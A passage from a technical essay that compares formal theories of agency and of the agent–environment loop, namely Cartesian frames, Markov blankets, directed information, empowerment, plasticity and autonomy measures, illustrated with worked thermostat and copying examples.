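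Observation enters the theory as a larger set of options. An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one when the property holds and the other when it does not. An agent that can observe whether the night is cold therefore has two more rows:

| | Mild night | Cold night |
|---|---|---|
| **On** | 78°F | 66°F |
| **Off** | 64°F | 52°F |
| **On only if cold** | 64°F | 66°F |
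| **On only if mild** | 78°F | 52°F |

The third row ensures comfort and the fourth prevents it, so the agent now controls comfort. The table also shows both ways of breaking the thermostat's loop. A timer has only the first two rows. If the wire to the furnace snaps, every row becomes 64°F and 52°F. Garrabrant and colleagues treat rows with identical entries as the same option, so the table shrinks to one row and the agent has no choice left.

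But an agent in a single frame cannot observe anything that it affects. If the agent could observe whether the morning temperature is above 60°F, it would need the option "off if above 60°F, on otherwise". On a cold night, "off" leads to 52°F, which requires "on", and "on" leads to 66°F, which requires "off", so no entry in the table satisfies this rule. The Alignment Newsletter states more generally that an observable property has to be entirely under the environment's control. In a closed loop, however, the agent has already influenced what it observes.

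We can fix this by adding time explicitly, so that the agent's options become whole policies and the worlds become whole histories. The resulting table is enormous even for a thermostat. If the thermostat gives two on/off commands in an evening, with one of 64 possible readings between them, it has 2⁶⁵ policies, because the second command can be different for each reading. To make the reading observable, we then count the first command as part of the environment of the agent that makes the remaining choices.

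The Alignment Newsletter illustrates this with a game of chess. Alice cannot base her first move on Bob's reply to it. Once her first move is treated as part of the environment, she can observe Bob's reply and use it to choose her second move. Repeating this step gives a series of frames, in each of which she controls less of the game and can observe more of it than in the one before. A continuing loop appears only across such a series.

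Cartesian frames are better suited to comparing boundaries. If Alice and Bob can each press a button, together they control whether it gets pressed. Alice alone can ensure that it gets pressed but can't prevent it, because Bob, who can also press it, is part of her environment. But the theory assumes that there are options to choose from, so we can't apply it directly to a deterministic description of a furnace or a brain, in which only one thing ever happens.

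### Acting on a model of the result

A proposal from AI safety research describes how an agent chooses an action. Let *A* be an action, *B* its result, and *A* → *B* a model of how the result depends on the action. An agent then has the form (*A* → *B*) → *A*, meaning that it takes in the model and returns an action.

The action depends on the model's prediction of its result, and the model exists before the action, so the dependence is not circular. The prediction guides the action, as the gap between state and goal does in Rosenblueth and colleagues' account.

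The proposal distinguishes between two systems that may behave identically. Suppose an investor can put up to $1 into a fund that returns $1.20 for every dollar. The investor puts in the full dollar, as does a machine that always invests a dollar. If the fund instead pays everyone $1.20 whatever they put in, the investor keeps the dollar and collects the money, but the machine still invests its dollar. Causal definitions of agency use this difference as a test, and the thermostat wired to an air conditioner fails it.

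However, the investor changes course only after finding out that the fund has changed. The formula contains no observation, and it works only because the example assumes that the agent's model matches the facts. That assumption takes the place of input from the world. The blindfolded walker also chooses by a model, but if someone moves a chair after the blindfold goes on, nothing corrects the outdated model.

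A similar gap can appear in more technical work. In *A relational theory of agency (and goals?)*, Baltieri (2023) started from a principle of control theory and tried to explain when a system contains a model of its environment. Baltieri found an assumption that raised the suspicion that the whole framework was open loop, and lists a version that allows for the agent's actions as a next step. Having a model of the world is separate from being in a loop with it, and a theory can easily explain the model without including the loop.

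### Signals that survive at a distance

All the models so far take the interface as given, but a companion proposal tries to derive it from the details of a system that matter at a distance. A star's interior is a complicated plasma, but almost nothing except the star's mass, position and momentum matters for the motion of a distant star. Similarly, when a laptop runs a short script that prints 63, someone across the room can see the 63 but cannot detect the transistor voltages, because air, light and distance wipe out that detail.

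According to this proposal, an agent's actions are the information about the agent that still matters far away, and its observations are the information about distant things that still matters to the agent. In the thermostat's room, trillions of air molecules move about, but little except their average energy affects the switch.

On this account, the boundary on the input side does not have to be exact. We can draw it at a person's eye, at the light-sensitive cells or at the optic nerve, and the summary of the distant scene stays much the same. The account also implies that an agent can be wrong about its own observations. It treats a thermostat's observation as the temperature of the house rather than the number on the thermometer, and a thermostat next to a fireplace receives a distorted version of that temperature.

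The proposal explains why an interface can be much narrower than the things on either side of it, but it does not distinguish agents from other things. Two stars orbiting each other exchange summaries for billions of years, and each star's motion affects the force that later acts on it, so they form a loop even though neither is an agent. The interface also depends on the observer's instruments, because someone who opens the laptop and attaches a probe can read the voltages.

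### A blanket around the inside

*Active inference* is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. It places a boundary of variables between the two sides of the loop. Like the beam between the two pendulum clocks, these variables form a Markov blanket. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and *b* for the blanket, the condition is

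p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

For example, suppose that half of all nights are cold, that a thermometer is right nine times in ten, and that a switch follows the thermometer nine times in ten. If we know only that the switch is set to "cold", the probability of a cold night is 82%. If we know that the thermometer shows "cold", the probability is 90% whatever the switch is set to, so the thermometer is a blanket between the switch and the night's temperature.

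The theory divides the blanket into *sensory states*, which the internal states do not influence directly, and *active states*, which the external states do not influence directly. With *s* for the sensory states and *a* for the active ones, the system develops as follows, apart from random noise:

dη/dt = f₁(η, s, a)

ds/dt = f₂(η, s, a)

da/dt = f₃(s, a, μ)

dμ/dt = f₄(s, a, μ).

The loop runs from the external states to the sensory states, then to the internal states, then to the active states, and back to the external states. Unlike Hutter's model, it runs in continuous time, so it does not need separate turns.

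Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, make a bold claim about such systems. They consider anything that has a blanket and has reached a *nonequilibrium steady state*, a pattern that stays statistically the same while the system keeps exchanging energy or matter with its surroundings. Such a thing, they argue, behaves as if it were inferring what lies outside. It does so by reducing its free energy, which, as *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) notes, is not a physical energy. In the original version it is

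F = −ln p(s, a, μ) + D[q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | s, a, μ)].

The first term is large when the system is in an unusual state. The second term measures the gap between what the system's internal states encode about the outside and what one could correctly infer about it. A thermostat-like system could reduce the first by acting on the room, and the second by updating its internal states.

### Does a loop have a blanket?

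*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) found that papers on the theory use "Markov blanket" for two different things: the pattern of direct influences in the four equations, and the statistical independence in the formula above them. The paper proves with small linear systems that neither implies the other.

For example, suppose a thermostat stores the average of the past hour's readings, and the walls of the house store heat over the same hour. The average and the walls have no direct connection. But even if we know the present reading and command, a high average still suggests warm walls, because both depend on what happened earlier. The present reading and command therefore don't form a statistical blanket, even though the influences have the right pattern. Loops are especially prone to this because what passed through the interface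 an hour ago can leave traces on both sides.

Some papers add a third condition that makes the mathematics easier. Biehl and colleagues show that this condition, together with the pattern of influences, turns the loop into a chain of external, sensory, active and internal states, in that order, where each set of states interacts directly only with its neighbours. In a house arranged this way, the furnace could heat the room only through the thermometer. As Biehl and colleagues conclude, it is doubtful whether "sensory" and "active" still mean anything here.

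Biehl and colleagues also disprove the original theorem about free energy. Even in a system that meets both definitions of a blanket, the internal states may encode nothing that satisfies the equation. When they do encode something that satisfies it, the result can differ from the correct inference by any amount. Biehl and colleagues note that their disproof does not apply to models in which a researcher builds an agent to minimise free energy, and does not show that the general idea is hopeless.

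In reply, Friston and colleagues accept that the two definitions are independent and restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both. They admit early papers did not make this explicit. They say the chain is a special case that may be common where influences have a short range, as in a cell whose membrane lies over the filaments that move it. They also accept that the gap between encoded and correct inferences can be any size, and treat it as the difference between approximate and exact inference.

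This saves the principle by narrowing it. In a footnote, Friston and colleagues describe an exception to their standard form, a circular pattern in which external states influence sensory states, which influence internal states, which influence active states, which influence external states. This pattern is the simplest closed loop, and a thermostat works in roughly this way. So we can't assume that a system in a loop with its surroundings has a blanket in Friston's sense.

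The term "Markov blanket" comes from Judea Pearl's work on *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Pearl's blanket is a tool for simplifying calculations, but the newer literature treats a blanket as a physical boundary that living things have and maintain. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) calls the first a Pearl blanket and the second a Friston blanket, and argues that the success of the first is no evidence for the second.

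Two of their arguments concern the loop directly. First, a Bayesian network cannot contain a cycle, so a loop has to be unrolled, with separate variables for each moment. Second, a Markov blanket does not show where the inside is. In an example network of 20 variables, choosing one variable as the inside gives a different blanket from choosing its neighbour.

Friston's simulation of a "primordial soup" has the same problem. Particles drift and interact until some appear to form a membrane around others. But Friston selects the eight most densely connected particles as the inside before looking for their Markov blanket. He also counts electrochemical influences and leaves out the mechanical forces in the same simulation, without explaining why.

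Among the replies, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) defends a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than the critics, arguing that even those who accept Friston blankets cannot get the promised results from them. A continuum is a reasonable view of models in general, but it does not help with the soup example, where the result depends on a choice the researcher made before finding any blanket.

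### A flat battery in each model

To compare how the models treat a continuing cycle, suppose that a robot's battery runs flat after 500 steps and nobody recharges it.

| Model | Where the loop appears | The robot after step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction model and AIXI: Hutter | In the two channels between agent and environment | Receives blanks and no reward, but still picks actions |
| Cartesian frames: Garrabrant and colleagues | In a series of frames | Has one option, because all its choices lead to the same world |
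| Choice by a model of results | Only if results correct the model | Falls outside the formula, which covers one choice at a time |
| Summaries at a distance | In two summaries that keep affecting each other | Has a summary that no longer responds to anything |
| Markov blanket: Friston and colleagues | In the influences among four sets of states | Has left the steady state that the theory assumes |

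Only the interaction model and active inference describe a full cycle, and both assume that it continues. Hutter fixes the number of steps in advance. Friston and colleagues stipulate the steady state, so their equations describe how a system behaves while it lasts but do not show that it will last. Cartesian frames represent the loop's breakdown most clearly, as a loss of options, but do not explain it.

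AIXI could still have a motive to recharge its battery. If the programs it considers likely predict no reward after the battery dies, it will look for a socket. But it cannot take into account the electricity used in choosing an action, because Hutter's model treats the policy as a mathematical function, which uses no power.

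## How can the two directions of influence be measured?

Hutter's interaction model specifies the channels between agent and environment but not how much information passes through them. Since mutual information is the same in both directions, measuring each direction separately requires directed information.

### Counting only what is new

As Abel and colleagues recount, Massey introduced *directed information* in 1990, building on Marko's 1973 theory of communication between two parties who both send and receive. Suppose that each action Aᵢ comes just before the observation Oᵢ with the same number. The directed information from actions to observations is

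I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁ … Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term is how much the actions so far reduce uncertainty about the current observation for someone who already knows all the earlier observations. A room that was warm five minutes ago is probably still warm, whatever the furnace has done since, so the term counts only the information that the actions add to the earlier temperature readings.

In the other direction, an observation can affect only the actions that come after it, so the sum starts at the second step:

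I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁ … Aᵢ₋₁).

The two quantities obey a conservation law. Together they equal the mutual information between the complete sequences:

I(A ; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A).

The mutual information between the two sequences is therefore the sum of the information flowing in each direction. When a timer issues the commands, no information flows from readings to commands, so all the mutual information comes from the flow from commands to readings. When there is feedback, mutual information overestimates the influence in either direction, as *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) points out.

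### Two rounds of noisy copying

In a small example of the calculation, an agent's first action, A₁, is a fair coin toss that gives 0 or 1. O₁ then copies A₁, A₂ copies O₁, and O₂ copies A₂, each with a 10% chance of error.

In the first round, the action and the observation share 0.531 bits, like the hidden coin and the faulty display. In the second round, we count only what A₂ adds to the information O₁ already gives about O₂. Two copying steps separate O₁ from O₂, so the two observations differ if exactly one step goes wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The uncertainty about O₂ is 0.680 bits for someone who knows only O₁, and 0.469 bits for someone who also knows A₂. The difference is 0.211 bits, so the information flowing from the actions to the observations totals 0.531 + 0.211 = 0.742 bits.

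Only one link runs the other way, from O₁ to A₂. The two actions differ 18% of the time, so the uncertainty about A₂ given A₁ is 0.680 bits. Knowing O₁ as well reduces it to 0.469 bits, so 0.211 bits flow from the observations to the actions.

The two directions add up to 0.953 bits, which matches the mutual information between actions and observations when calculated directly. The pair of actions has an entropy of 1.680 bits, and so does the pair of observations. All four signals together have a joint entropy of 2.407 bits, which comes from one coin toss and three chances of error. The mutual information is therefore 1.680 + 1.680 − 2.407 = 0.953 bits.

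Each link carries 0.531 bits on its own, so the three would add up to 1.593 bits. The directed total is lower because much of what the later links carry repeats the result of the original coin toss.

The result also depends on knowing which signal came first in each round. *Directed Information* (2026) gives a version of the conservation law that separates out the exchange within a single time step. Here that exchange is 0.742 bits, which is all of the actions' influence on the observations. An observer who wrongly believed that the observation came first in each round would calculate 0.953 bits from observations to actions and none in the other direction from the same data.

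The 0.211 bits also measure the gap between watching the agent's actions and forcing them, which follows from *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011). If we see the agent send 0 and then 1, the probability that the observation in between was a 1 is 50%, because a single copying error on either side of it would explain the change. If we force the agent to send 0 and then 1, the probability is only 10%, because a forced action is no evidence about what preceded it.

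### What an agent could do, and what it does

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a general measure of how good a situation is for an agent. A bacterium surrounded by sugar, a chimpanzee with high rank and a person with money in the bank all have more options than their less fortunate peers. Counting the available actions would not be enough, because several actions may have the same result. They therefore treated the path from an agent's actions, through the world, to its sensor as a communication channel, and defined *empowerment* as the capacity of that channel:

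max I(A₁ … Aₙ ; Oₙ).

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the *n* actions. Only effects the agent can perceive count. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment.

Empowerment in this sense is a potential, because it depends on how the agent could affect the world, whether or not it ever does (*Empowerment – an Introduction*, 2013). A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, even when both are parked.

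The 2005 formula is open-loop, since the agent picks the whole sequence of actions in advance. In a 2011 thesis Capdepuy let the agent choose each action in the light of what it has already observed, and replaced mutual information with directed information:

max I(A → O), over all available policies.

Feedback can make a large difference to empowerment. Suppose a wall panel has two red buttons and two blue ones. A lamp first shows which colour is live, and each colour is equally likely. One live button turns a light on and the other turns it off, while pressing a dead button leaves the light to a coin toss. An agent that sees the lamp before pressing has complete control of the light, so its empowerment is 1 bit. An agent that must choose its button before the lamp comes on can send at most half a bit, because whatever mix of buttons it uses, on average half of its presses are on dead buttons.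 The 2005 formula gives this agent 0.19 bits, because it uses only the final reading and so ignores the lamp.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that the closed-loop figure can never be the smallest, because every fixed sequence of actions is also a policy and the final reading is part of the full sequence of readings. But limited memory can cancel the advantage. An agent that sees the lamp but forgets the colour before pressing is back to half a bit. More generally, losing policies for lack of memory or computing power can lower an agent's empowerment but never raise it.

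Abel and colleagues define an agent's *plasticity* as the maximum directed information from its observations to its actions over a set of environments. They use an extended version of directed information to compare any two stretches of time.

Empowerment and plasticity also have actual versions, which are calculated for one policy in one environment without maximising anything. The copying agent's actual empowerment is 0.742 bits and its actual plasticity is 0.211.

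These definitions give a precise form to Abel and colleagues' conjecture that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Whether a given system meets this condition depends heavily on which version of the two quantities we use.

### A perfect copier with no plasticity

We might expect the copying agent to become more plastic as its errors disappear. Changing the error rate of all three links gives these values, in bits:

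| Chance of error | Actions to observations | Observations to actions | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.461 | 0.182 | 0.643 |
| 10% | 0.742 | 0.211 | 0.953 |
| 2% | 0.956 | 0.097 | 1.053 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without noise, the agent copies every observation perfectly, yet its plasticity is zero. All four signals equal the result of the same coin toss, so A₁ already determines O₁, and O₁ adds no information about A₂. With noise, O₁ sometimes contains an error, which is the only new information the agent receives from outside, and A₂ usually repeats that error.

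Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity is positive only if, at some step, knowing the observations and the earlier actions leaves less uncertainty about an action than knowing the earlier actions alone. This never happens in a deterministic environment, because the past actions determine all the past observations. So every agent in such an environment has zero plasticity, even if it attends closely to what it observes.

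The same argument works with the roles reversed. If a policy contains no randomness, the past observations determine the actions. Knowing the actions then cannot improve a prediction of the next observation that already uses the past ones, so the agent's actual empowerment is zero.

These results imply that a thermostat's actual plasticity and actual empowerment can both be zero, even though it is a standard example of a closed loop. They are zero in the cycle that began at 6:00 because the house and the thermostat each followed a fixed rule. In a real house, draughts and changes in the weather make the readings unpredictable, so the thermostat's plasticity is positive. Its actual empowerment is still zero, because anyone with the list of readings can work out every command.

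The conjecture therefore makes sense only with the potential versions. Under these, the thermostat passes because some environments would influence its commands and some policies would influence its readings. The timer fails because no environment can influence it, and the thermostat with the snapped wire fails because no policy can affect what it reads. The drawback is that a system's plasticity may come from environments it is never in. A frost alarm in a tropical greenhouse has potential plasticity, but nothing there ever changes its output.

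Abel and colleagues mention another solution, which is to measure how observations influence an agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions. An agent that can remember only five observations has lost some of its history by the seventh step. Even a deterministic environment may then look random to it, so an observation can still give it new information. Under this approach, a limit on memory helps create plasticity.

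### Measuring by intervention

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define *information flow* as the amount of information that a variable passes on when an experimenter sets its value from outside. This is similar to how a hydrologist traces where a river flows by adding a dye that the water does not already contain.

Ay and Polani compare two pairs of switches. In one pair, each switch copies the other's last position, while in the second pair, each switch reverses its own. If one switch in each pair starts at 0 and the other at 1, both pairs alternate in the same way for ever, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. *Transfer entropy*, a close relative of directed information, is zero for both. Ay and Polani's measure of information flow is 1 bit for the pair that copies and 0 for the pair that does not interact.

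Intervention also gives a sensible result for the perfect copier. If an experimenter sets O₁ by a coin toss, A₂ always matches it, so 1 bit flows from the observation to the action. If the copier has a 10% chance of error, the flow is 0.531 bits, compared with a directed information of 0.211 bits.

However, information flow depends on what else the experimenter sets. Suppose that an agent's last action was a coin toss and its next observation, O₁, is a random instruction to "repeat" or "switch", which it always obeys. If the experimenter sets only the instruction, the next action is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the flow is zero. If the experimenter also sets the last action, the flow is 1 bit. But for the perfect copier, setting the last action reduces the flow to zero, because Ay and Polani's formula gives O₁ only the values it would naturally take after that action, and there is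 only one.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, raise this objection and propose to cut the link instead. They feed the receiving end with random values that occur as often as the real ones did but have no connection to them. The strength of the link is the distance, in bits, between the system's behaviour before and after the cut. For the link from observation to action, the four methods give:

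| Agent's rule | Directed information | Flow, setting the observation | Flow, setting the earlier action too | Cutting the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with 10% error | 0.211 | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.531 |
| Copy perfectly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Obey "repeat" or "switch" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only cutting the link detects the agent's response in all three cases. But this method can miss the influence of redundant links, as Janzing and colleagues illustrate with an error-correcting code. Similarly, if a thermostat followed the majority of three identical thermometers, cutting the link from any one of them would change nothing, so each link would have a strength of zero, even though cutting all three would make the commands random. The experimenter therefore has to decide which links to cut together.

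Interventions also require access to the system or a causal model of it. Janzing and colleagues concede that perfect copying is a somewhat unfair test of transfer entropy, since no record of the signals could reveal the interaction. Directed information is still useful for measuring how much new information passes around a running loop. Intervention is better for finding out whether the loop is closed, because a loop is closed if changing the observations would change the actions, even when nobody changes the observations.

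### The environment passes the same test

Since agents and environments are interchangeable in this framework, an environment also has plasticity and empowerment. It receives the agent's actions as its observations, so its plasticity is I(A → O), which is also the agent's empowerment. The environment's empowerment is I(O → A), which is also the agent's plasticity. Abel and colleagues therefore call plasticity the mirror of empowerment. In the noisy-copy example, the environment has a plasticity of 0.742 bits and an empowerment of 0.211 bits.

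Suppose an agent meets the conjectured criterion, so that I(A → O) and I(O → A) are both positive. The first is the environment's plasticity and the second is its empowerment, so the environment meets the criterion too. The proof also works for the potential versions, as long as we judge both sides over the same policies and environments.

Sometimes it is right to count both sides as agents. In Abel and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob play poker, and each is the other's environment. Each player's plasticity is the other's empowerment, and both are agents. If Alice wins more chips, she has more bets to choose from, so she gains empowerment and Bob can become more plastic.

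When a person adjusts a shower, the plumbing also has influence in both directions. It responds to the tap, and the water temperature affects what the person does next. If plumbing is not an agent, then influence in both directions is not sufficient for agency, and that half of the conjecture is false. The other half, that such influence is necessary, may still be true.

Replacing directed information with interventions does not help identify the agent, because an experimenter can cut the link into the plumbing as easily as the link into the person. The criterion therefore tests for a closed loop, but identifying the agent requires something more, such as a goal or a boundary.

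The mirror result also implies that a designer cannot, by changing an agent's policy, give it any empowerment in an environment that its actions do not affect.

### A shared budget

Since the two directions add up to the mutual information, an agent's empowerment and plasticity draw on a single budget. Two sequences can never share more information than the smaller of them could hold. For one policy in one environment, over the same stretches of time, this gives

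empowerment + plasticity ≤ the smaller of *k* log₂|A| and *m* log₂|O|.

Here *k* is the number of actions, *m* is the number of observations, and |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible values for an action and an observation. If a thermostat sends twelve on/off commands an hour, its two directions of influence can total at most 12 bits an hour, although twelve readings an hour with 64 possible values each could carry 72 bits.

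The bound that Abel and colleagues print is slightly too low, because it counts the steps from *a* to *b* as *b* − *a* instead of *b* − *a* + 1. For a single step, the printed bound on the total is therefore zero. Yet if the agent tosses a coin at that step and the environment echoes the result, 1 bit passes from actions to observations. The formula also pairs the length of the action sequence with the number of possible observations, and the length of the observation sequence with the number of possible actions, which matters when the two sequences differ in length. The argument behind the theorem holds once both errors are corrected.

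Abel and colleagues infer that an agent can't have the greatest possible plasticity and the greatest possible empowerment at once. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, a coin toss decides at every step whether the light is on, so the mouse gets the most information from the light but has no control over it. In the rightmost room, the lever decides, so the mouse controls the light completely but learns nothing from it. In the rooms between, the lever works some of the time, and more often in rooms further to the right. The mouse can still have high plasticity at one time and high empowerment at another by moving between rooms, since the theorem applies only to the two quantities over the same period.

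Most systems are well below the bound, though. The noisy-copy example uses 0.953 bits of its 2-bit budget, and when its error rate falls from 20% to 10%, empowerment and plasticity both rise. Abel and colleagues overstate the relationship when they write that an agent's plasticity strictly determines the empowerment it can achieve. Plasticity sets an upper limit on empowerment, and raising one requires lowering the other only when the budget is used up.

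*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) studies an agent that pursues plasticity alone. Its method scores each situation by the information that the next state will pass to the next action, plus a discounted score for what comes later. It then improves the policy until the scores stop changing. The test problem has two states and two actions. In state 1 the action determines the next state, but in state 0 the agent has no such control. The method converged to a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

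The most plastic policy in this problem always takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1. Because it has no randomness, its actions can be predicted from the states, so its actual empowerment is zero, like the thermostat's. Yet the agent's action in state 1 still determines the next state, since action 0 takes it to state 0 and action 1 would have kept it in state 1. The most empowered policy that Lucas and Precup found has some randomness in both states. In state 1 it takes action 1 two times out of three, which often keeps the agent in the state where its actions affect what happens next.

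The figure of 0.92 bits is probably too high for directed information. Suppose that state 0 leads to each state half of the time. The most plastic policy then spends two thirds of its time in state 0, and the entropy of a single action is 0.918 bits, which matches the reported figure. But after action 0, the next state and action are certain. Only the steps that follow state 0 add information, so the directed information is about 0.67 bits per step. Lucas and Precup themselves note a discrepancy between their equation and the definition based on directed information.

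In a larger test, the agent moved on a grid with two rooms, each across a bridge. In one room it could move wherever it chose, and in the other every move took it to a random square. The agent headed for the random room, where it could react to something new at every step but had no influence over where it went.

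## What makes one side of the loop the agent and the other the environment?

When a person adjusts a shower, the plumbing's plasticity equals the person's empowerment, so their influence on each other cannot show which is the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues identified the agent as the side that modulates the interaction, but admitted that their account of modulation was incomplete. Several others have looked for a different asymmetry. One paper argues that the answer always depends on choices the person asking has to make.

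### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose a different price if its customers became more price-sensitive.

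Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square the other 10%. Three ordinary variables describe one trial: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese.

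Each ordinary variable has a *mechanism variable*, which sets how it depends on the others. For the position, this is the chance of moving as chosen. For the cheese, it is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and for the choice, it is the mouse's policy. An experimenter can change the first two and see whether the policy follows:

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if the mouse chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left |
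|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that knows about these changes should go right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. Within a trial, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Between the mechanisms, influence runs the other way, from the consequences to the policy. This asymmetry distinguishes the agent from the environment, because the ice does not become more slippery when the mouse adopts a new policy.

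The same kind of experiment can separate goals from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese turn up regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a means. The cheese leads to nothing else in the model, and the mouse adjusts to it as long as the mouse's choice makes a difference. Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore labels the cheese as the goal.

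The mouse also needs a chance to learn about each change, so the experimenter keeps the new ice in place for many trials and records the policy the mouse settles on. A change in a single trial after that would come too late to affect the policy.

### The thermostat and its designer

A thermostat fails this test, as the air conditioner example showed. But Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, because its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known that "on" would cool the room. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but a finished policy that no longer learns would stay the same if its environment changed.

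Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, extends this to living things in an online discussion, *discovering agents*. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he says it reflects "an agentic decision by evolution". He contrasts such cases with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

We need this contrast to find the agent in a loop because furnaces, like thermostats, have designers. A manufacturer who learned that future thermostats would use "off" as the signal for heat would reverse the furnace's wiring. Both sides of the thermostat's loop therefore pass the test if creation processes count, and neither side passes if they don't.

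A commenter in the same discussion objects that somebody first has to decide which variables are mechanisms. Everitt replies that repetition partly settles this. In a repeated game, the policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first, and merging the rounds turns this dependence into a link between mechanisms. The method suits creatures whose policies change slowly, but another commenter, Roman Leventov, points out that people can switch policies in response to a single event. The line between an event and the rule behind it is therefore hardest to draw for people, who are the clearest cases of agency.

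The procedure can also give the wrong number of agents. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a person and a robot that share the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

### How far a system determines its own next state

Another approach is to ask how much of what a system does next comes from the system itself. Nils Bertschinger and others proposed a measure of this in *Autonomy* (2008). If S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment, the measure is

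I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …).

A system's autonomy is how much its present state helps to predict its next state when we already know the environment's history. It can be positive only if the environment does not completely fix the next state, a condition known as *non-heteronomy*. A machine that tosses coins meets this condition, because nothing outside it fixes the next result, but it has zero autonomy because its present state doesn't help to predict that result.

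The thermostat's autonomy score depends on how many past readings we include. We take its state to be its last command. In four of the nine steps of the cycle that began at 6:00, the current reading alone doesn't determine the next command, because 64.5°F and 65.5°F each occur once while the room is warming and once while it is cooling. Adding the last command determines the next one in all four steps, so the thermostat has 4/9, or about 0.44, bits of autonomy per step. If we include the previous reading as well as the current one, we can tell whether the room is warming or cooling, and the score falls to zero.

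The house scores higher on the same short history. If we know only the current command, there are three possible next temperatures when the furnace is on and six when it is off. The present temperature determines which one occurs, which gives the house about 2.25 bits. So by this measure the house is more autonomous than its thermostat, which doesn't help us identify the agent. The result makes some sense, because a house stores heat, and Bertschinger (2009), in a short report also titled *Autonomy*, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

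Autonomy is also harder to measure when influence runs in both directions. Suppose two lamps always match and change together in one minute out of ten. Each lamp's measured autonomy is zero if we account for the other lamp's history and 0.531 bits if we don't. If the first lamp controls the second, the first should be credited with all 0.531 bits, but the record would look the same if the second controlled the first.

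*Autonomy* recommends ignoring the environment's history when the system fully controls its environment. When the two influence each other, it offers a causal version of the measure, which requires us to know how the parts are connected. Even this leaves some cases unsettled, such as the agent that obeys "repeat" or "switch". Only the instruction and the agent's last action together predict what it does next, so there is no fair way to divide the credit between the agent and its environment.

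### Patterns that act and perceive

To use the autonomy measure, we must already know which variables belong to the system. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to remove this requirement. Biehl starts with a miniature universe, a set of variables that change step by step according to fixed probabilities. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule. It contains gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. We can't identify a glider with a fixed set of cells, because it keeps moving to new ones.

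Biehl therefore looks for patterns spread over both space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For each way of dividing a pattern into parts, the test divides the probability of the whole pattern by the product of the probabilities of its parts, then takes the logarithm. The pattern's score is the lowest of these values.

Suppose that two unconnected lamps are each set by a coin toss and never change afterwards. The pattern "lamp 1 is on at noon and at one o'clock" has a probability of 1/2. Each of its two parts also has a probability of 1/2, so their product is 1/4. The whole pattern is twice as likely as that, which gives a score of 1 bit. If we add "lamp 2 is on at noon", the probability of the whole falls to 1/4. Splitting off lamp 2 also gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the score is zero. The first lamp's history is therefore an *entity*, but the pattern that includes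 both lamps is not.

Biehl defines actions and perceptions by comparing possible histories. An entity acts at a given moment if two histories have the same surroundings at that moment but the entity continues differently, so its surroundings don't determine what it does next. This extends non-heteronomy to patterns that move. For perception, Biehl keeps the entity's past the same and varies its surroundings. If two surroundings have the same effect on what the entity becomes, it perceives no difference between them.

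This approach breaks the symmetry in one respect, because the environment is whatever remains when we remove the entity, and it need not be an entity itself. But Biehl notes that soap bubbles also have parts that make each other more probable, and leaves the definition of goals to others. The calculations are infeasible for large systems without major approximations, and Biehl's examples contain only two variables.

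### A system's summaries of itself

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for an asymmetry inside the system. They propose that an agent compresses its detailed state into a few summary variables (*internal coarse-graining*), which then constrain the details (*downward causation*). Downward causation requires no new physical forces. A summary variable restricts what the small parts do, as a cell's membrane restricts where its molecules can react.

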